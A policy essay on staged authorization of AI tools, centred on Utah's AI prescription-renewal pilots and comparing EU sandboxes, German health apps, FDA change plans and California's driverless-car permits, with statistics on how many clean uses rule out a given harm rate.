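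The regulator also has to be willing to use its powers, and patients who want a drug can make that very difficult. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same muscle-wasting disease as Exondys 51, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA gave it full approval for children who could still walk and extended early approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the drug. Parents protested, and the agency reversed the decision for patients who could walk. A regulator that grants provisional approval should allow for the chance that it will not withdraw the drug promptly if later evidence is disappointing.

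## Staged authorization for AI systems

Accelerated approval opens a drug to every eligible patient at once, so thousands may take it before anyone learns that it doesn't work. Staged authorization of an AI tool starts with a small group and adds more people only when the results so far meet conditions set in advance. This lets some people benefit early from a good tool and limits how many have used a harmful one by the time the harm becomes clear.

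Utah has one of the best-documented schemes. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one product for a limited time, as long as the agency that regulates the profession also signs. It did this in October 2025 for Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, doctors check every renewal afterwards. In phase three, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

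### Six decisions to make before the first use

The developer should first show that the tool works on the task it will do. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. But an urgent-care patient usually has a new problem, while a prescription renewal depends on how a long-standing condition has changed. Comparing the software's answers on a few thousand past renewal requests with what doctors decided would have been more relevant and exposed nobody to risk. Practising specialists reviewed the proposal before launch, and the state added many of the safeguards they suggested.

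Institutions next decide who may use the tool and on what data. Doctronic can only renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, from an original list of 192. It can't change a dose or handle controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle, and the software checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription. These narrow limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, and make the uses similar enough that one group's results are some evidence of how the next group will fare.

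Data limits are harder to set. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to consult each patient's health record from their regular doctor. Without it, the software depends heavily on what patients remember and choose to mention. But the memorandum also considers how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, which is the right comparison. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Requiring a record could also exclude people with no regular doctor, who are among those the scheme is meant to help.

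Then the institution has to decide what to record. Doctronic reports monthly on how many renewals its software approved and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The requirement to report harm is weak, because a patient who is hospitalized after a bad renewal may never tell the company. The same problem hid the heart attacks caused by Vioxx. The state could get a better count of harm by calling a random sample of patients a month after each renewal.

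The conditions for stopping also need to be in writing before launch. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in its pilots for diagnosing and treating patients must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription in advance. For minor harms, a pilot should pause at a set number of cases. If the state would tolerate one minor harm per 1,000 renewals, it should expect about three in 3,000. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so seven is a reasonable point at which to pause.

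Permission should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. Utah's agreements last up to 12 months, and either the office or the company can end them sooner. Doctronic's was due to expire in October 2026. When an agreement ends, the ordinary rule applies again, so a company that wants to continue has to come back with evidence.

Finally, someone other than the developer should decide whether the tool moves to the next stage. In Utah the office decides, and a tool that misses a benchmark can't advance. But in phase one, Doctronic's own doctors judged whether the software was right, and the office's official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

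In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the state had not consulted the board on these decisions and asking it to suspend the scheme immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to continue phase one, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time, a position that would rule out phases two and three. The board and the office now have a joint working group. If they had formed it before launch, they could have argued about the later phases before any patient enrolled.

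### How many uses a stage needs

Suppose a tool harms a share p of the people who use it. The chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n uses without harm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The table applies the rule to a tool that people use 100 times a day.

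| Uses without harm | Time needed | Harm rate ruled out | Harm that could still be happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 days | Above 1% | About one person a day |
| 3,000 | 30 days | Above 0.1% | One person every ten days |
| 30,000 | 300 days | Above 0.01% | One person every 100 days |

A month without incident is consistent with a rate of 36 injuries a year. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as long, unless more people use the tool.

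The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one case of harm and 6.3/n after two. A stage designed to rule out rates above 0.1 percent would therefore need about 4,700 uses instead of 3,000 if one case occurred.

The same rule also limits how large the next stage can be. After n uses without harm, a further M uses could cause up to about 3M/n harms. A stage ten times as large as all earlier use could therefore cause up to about 30. An institution that would accept 30 minor rashes could authorize that stage. If each harm is a stroke and the institution would accept only one, the next stage can be at most a third as large as all earlier use.

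Utah's original plan moved from 250 patients in phase one to 1,000 in phase two. Even if no harms were observed in phase one, phase two could harm up to 12 patients. That would be acceptable for learning whether the software works if the harm were taking the wrong allergy tablet. But the drug list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong renewal can cause a serious bleed and a wrong refusal can lead to a clot.

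Having doctors check the work makes small stages much more informative, because mistakes are more common than injuries. Suppose one mistaken renewal in 20 would hurt the patient. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the mistake rate is below 1.2 percent, and the rate of harm is below 0.06 percent. Establishing that limit by counting injuries alone would take 5,000 renewals without an injury. This method depends on the reviewers noticing the mistakes and on a decent estimate of how often a mistake causes harm.

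The choice of measure also matters. For pilots that start new treatments, Utah requires doctors to agree with the software at least 95 percent of the time and the software to miss none of its mandatory stopping conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of Doctronic's recommended renewals in the first five months. After a second doctor reviewed the disagreements, at least one doctor had approved 97 percent.

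The 97 percent figure is too favorable because getting a second opinion only when the first doctor said no can raise the figure but never lower it. For a fair comparison, a second doctor would also have to review some renewals that the first approved. But the 91 percent figure may be too harsh. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a flawless tool could fail a 95 percent test because of ordinary differences between doctors. A gate based on serious disagreements would avoid this problem.

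A tool can also pass or fail a stage by chance. In a stage of 250 cases that requires 95 percent agreement, a tool with a true agreement rate of 93 percent would pass about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would fail about half the time.

### When a clean record misleads

The 3/n rule works only if people record every harm. If they record only a share r of the harms, the limit becomes 3/(r × n). If 94 percent of harms go unreported, as in the earlier estimate for reactions to some drugs, 3,000 apparently clean uses rule out only harm rates above about 1.7 percent. Checking only a sample also raises the limit. Under the Doctronic agreement, doctors review all of the 1,000 patients' renewals in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a 10 percent check. Reviewing 1,000 renewals without finding a mistake rules out mistake rates above 0.3 percent,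 while reviewing 100 rules out only rates above 3 percent.

It also assumes that the uses are alike. Suppose a tool harms only patients with kidney disease, who make up 2 percent of its users, and harms one in 50 of them. A stage of 300 uses would include about six of these patients and have an 89 percent chance of showing no harm. To rule out a rate above 1 percent in that group, the stage would need 300 kidney patients, or about 15,000 uses. Recruiting more kidney patients would be much faster.

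Utah at first let Doctronic move to phase two after 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug. Some patients accounted for two or three of those renewals. The state then changed the rule so that each group of drugs has to reach 250 renewals separately. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which belongs to a class of heart-rhythm drugs that killed many Americans in the 1980s.

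An update in the middle of a stage can invalidate the count. If people use a tool 100 times a day and the supplier replaces the model every month, no version gets beyond about 3,000 uses, and nobody can rule out harm rates below 0.1 percent for any of them. Smaller adjustments matter too. Reviewers thought Doctronic's software had been too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to a doctor, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could tune the system to approve more. The tuned system would approve borderline cases that the old one had sent to a doctor, so the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply.

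Repeating every stage of authorization after each update would be wasteful. An institution can keep its past cases, run the new version on all of them and send a doctor only the ones where the answer changed. If 2 percent of 3,000 answers changed, the doctor would read 60 cases. The new version would then need a shorter live stage to find problems that the old cases don't contain.

Some failures also happen all at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic signals out and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. The cars had driven millions of miles by then, but few of those would have been in a city-wide blackout. A tool that fails in rare conditions needs a test that creates those conditions. Utah did something like this when outside testers tried to make Doctronic's software misbehave. They found potential weaknesses, though the state judged that the safeguards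 made harm to typical users unlikely.

Detecting slow harms takes time as well as enough uses. A tool used 100 times a day reaches 300 uses in three days, but a patient on the wrong dose may feel fine for a month. The stage should stay the same size until harm would normally have appeared in its most recent users.

### Schemes in other places

The European Union's AI Act uses regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, following an agreed plan. Participation is voluntary, and developers mainly want it for help complying with the Act. Member states originally had until August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one running, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced plans. Spain's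 sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems and led to compliance guidelines, published in December 2025, that have already benefited developers who never took part.

In July 2026 the EU moved the deadline for countries to open sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) says most of the postponed high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will therefore give developers four months of testing before those duties begin. The European Parliament notes that the EU's AI Office may also open a sandbox. Marcelin warns that countries with different resources could run sandboxes of different strictness, and developers may choose the easiest.

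Germany gives provisional permission to health apps, such as programmes for insomnia or back pain, under a 2019 law. The regulator decides within three months whether an app is safe, protects patients' data and has a plausible case for improving care. If so, doctors can prescribe it and public health insurers must pay for it, while the maker has 12 months to prove the benefit, extendable by up to 12 more. Most of the early apps entered this way, and several later left the list of prescribable apps because their makers could not show a benefit. The time limit is stricter than the FDA's for drugs, but the number of patients isn't limited. Makers also set their own price for the first year, so they earn money before anyone knows whether the app works.

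Since a change in the law in late 2022, a company applying to the FDA for authorization of a medical device can include a plan for later changes. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This avoids a wait of several months for each change, and the FDA still judges the tests before seeing the results. However, the plan can only cover changes the company foresees.

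The US Defense Department uses two kinds of permission that avoid waiting for a full authority to operate. An interim authorization to test lets a team test a system on a real network, normally for under 90 days, but not use it for real work. The team gets security evidence that it couldn't get in a laboratory, and nobody comes to depend on the system. A continuous authorization suits software that changes every week. The official approves a team's way of building and monitoring software instead of approving each version, and can withdraw that approval if monitoring reveals problems. Continuous authorization only works for a team that already has good monitoring, so it does little for a small company's first product. FedRAMP's classes instead widen with the sensitivity of the data.

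California's scheme has the longest record of those covered here. Since 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles has issued separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying paying passengers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver. Six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits for full driverless service. Waymo, the largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025.

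One of the three, Cruise, later lost its permits. In August 2023, days after the state let it charge for rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Halving the fleet roughly halves daily incidents but doesn't make each mile safer. On 2 October another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended the driverless permits later that month, after allegations that Cruise had paused the crash video before the dragging. Cruise never got them back, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service.

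The DMV changed its rules in April 2026. It can now order a self-driving car company to run fewer cars, stay out of certain areas, operate for fewer hours or put a safety driver back in. The company can get a restriction lifted by providing data that shows it has fixed the problem. These options make it easier to act early, because a regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down will hesitate to use it. The DMV had acted against only two companies in the eight years before the change.

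The new rules also require companies to test a car for at least 50,000 miles at each stage, or a heavy truck for 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a serious fault rule out a fault rate higher than about one in 17,000 miles, which is little more than a year of ordinary driving. That is enough to stop a very bad car, but not to compare it with a human driver on fatal crashes. U.S. road deaths occur at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

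The table compares the schemes. Nolla Health, in the second row, is a Utah pilot that prescribes acne creams.

| Scheme | Limit on early use | Time limit | Result or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Doctronic | 250 renewals per drug group, each approved by a doctor | 12 months, extendable | Still in phase one after seven months |
| Utah, Nolla | 100 patients, then 500 | Ends 5 October 2027 | Began in September 2026 |
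| EU sandboxes | Agreed test plan | Set in each plan | One of 27 countries had one running in August 2025 |
| German health apps | None on patient numbers | 12 months, plus up to 12 | Several apps removed for lack of proof |
| FDA change plans | Only changes listed in advance | None | Unforeseen changes may need a new application |
| Defense test authorization | Testing only | Usually under 90 days | No benefit to users during the test |
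| California driverless cars | Test miles with a driver, then without | None at full service | One of three companies lost its permits |

### How staged schemes fail

Many AI pilots never expand beyond the pilot stage. The European Commission has collected nearly 1,500 examples of AI use in the public sector, and the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that 58 percent were still planned, in development or at the pilot stage. Some were probably new, and the share in full use has been growing. But the OECD could find few updated reports on pilots' results, and a British parliamentary committee found that the government had no systematic way of collecting the lessons from its pilots.

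In Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot in Utah, each drug group must now reach 250 renewals before leaving phase one. This cautious rule makes sense, but in a small state some groups may get so few requests that they stay in phase one until the agreement ends. Doctors have to approve every renewal in that phase, so the software saves them less time than it eventually should. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. If the pilot never reaches those phases, the state won't learn what benefits it lost through the delay. It would be better to measure benefit from the start and to set a date by which the office must widen the pilot, repeat the stage for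 a stated reason, or close the pilot.

The office also has other work, and the slides for the medical board include a request for help with about 40 new proposals. Somebody has to check monthly reports from every running pilot, so a scheme that approves new pilots faster than it finishes old ones will eventually slow down like any other busy review office.

Temporary permission can also become permanent, as it effectively has for the drug Exondys 51. In Utah, a 12-month pilot might run for two or three years, because Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months while the office's guidance allows two. An extension should require evidence that the company didn't have at the previous decision, because without it the office is only postponing a refusal.

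In California, monitoring became weaker as use grew. Under the 2018 rules, companies still testing had to report crashes to the DMV, along with every time the self-driving system had to be switched off. Once a company had a permit for full service, those duties ended. Crash reports still reached federal regulators, but the DMV learned about cars stalled in traffic only from social media and the news. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority had described such cases, drawn from emergency calls, in a letter to another state agency. It thought the calls represented only a fraction of the stoppages, since most happened late at night with few people around. The new rules require companies to report every stoppage that needs a person to move the car, and how long it lasted.

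Direct evidence that officials ignore the reports they receive is harder to find, since an unread report leaves no record. The blank entries in the US federal inventories suggest that nobody checked them for months. A simple safeguard is to name one official who must answer each report in writing, and to have the company occasionally include a fictitious incident to test whether anyone is reading the reports.

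The most common weakness of staged authorization is that the stages are too small to reveal rare harm, which is partly unavoidable. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the Nolla pilot, in which doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the software issues them, and then review only a weekly sample. Even if all 600 patients do well, the harm rate could be as high as 0.5 percent. That risk seems acceptable for acne creams in adults, because the software can't prescribe pills or treat severe cases, and the likely harm is irritated skin. But 600 patients would be far too few for a tool that adjusted insulin.

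*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, describes the Doctronic pilot as a measured step, which is fair for the first phase. It is harder to decide how far to trust the software with blood thinners after 250 clean renewals. A regulator could reasonably require doctors to approve blood thinner renewals for much longer than it does for allergy tablets. Utah has taken a version of this approach in its second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limited to maintenance drugs for mental health conditions.

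Some harms, like the blood clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, are too rare for any stage to reveal. A tool that passes every stage still needs someone to count harms afterwards, with the power to move it back to an earlier stage. California moved the driverless-car company Pony.ai back after a 2021 crash. The DMV withdrew its permit and about a year later allowed it to test again, but only with a safety driver in the car.
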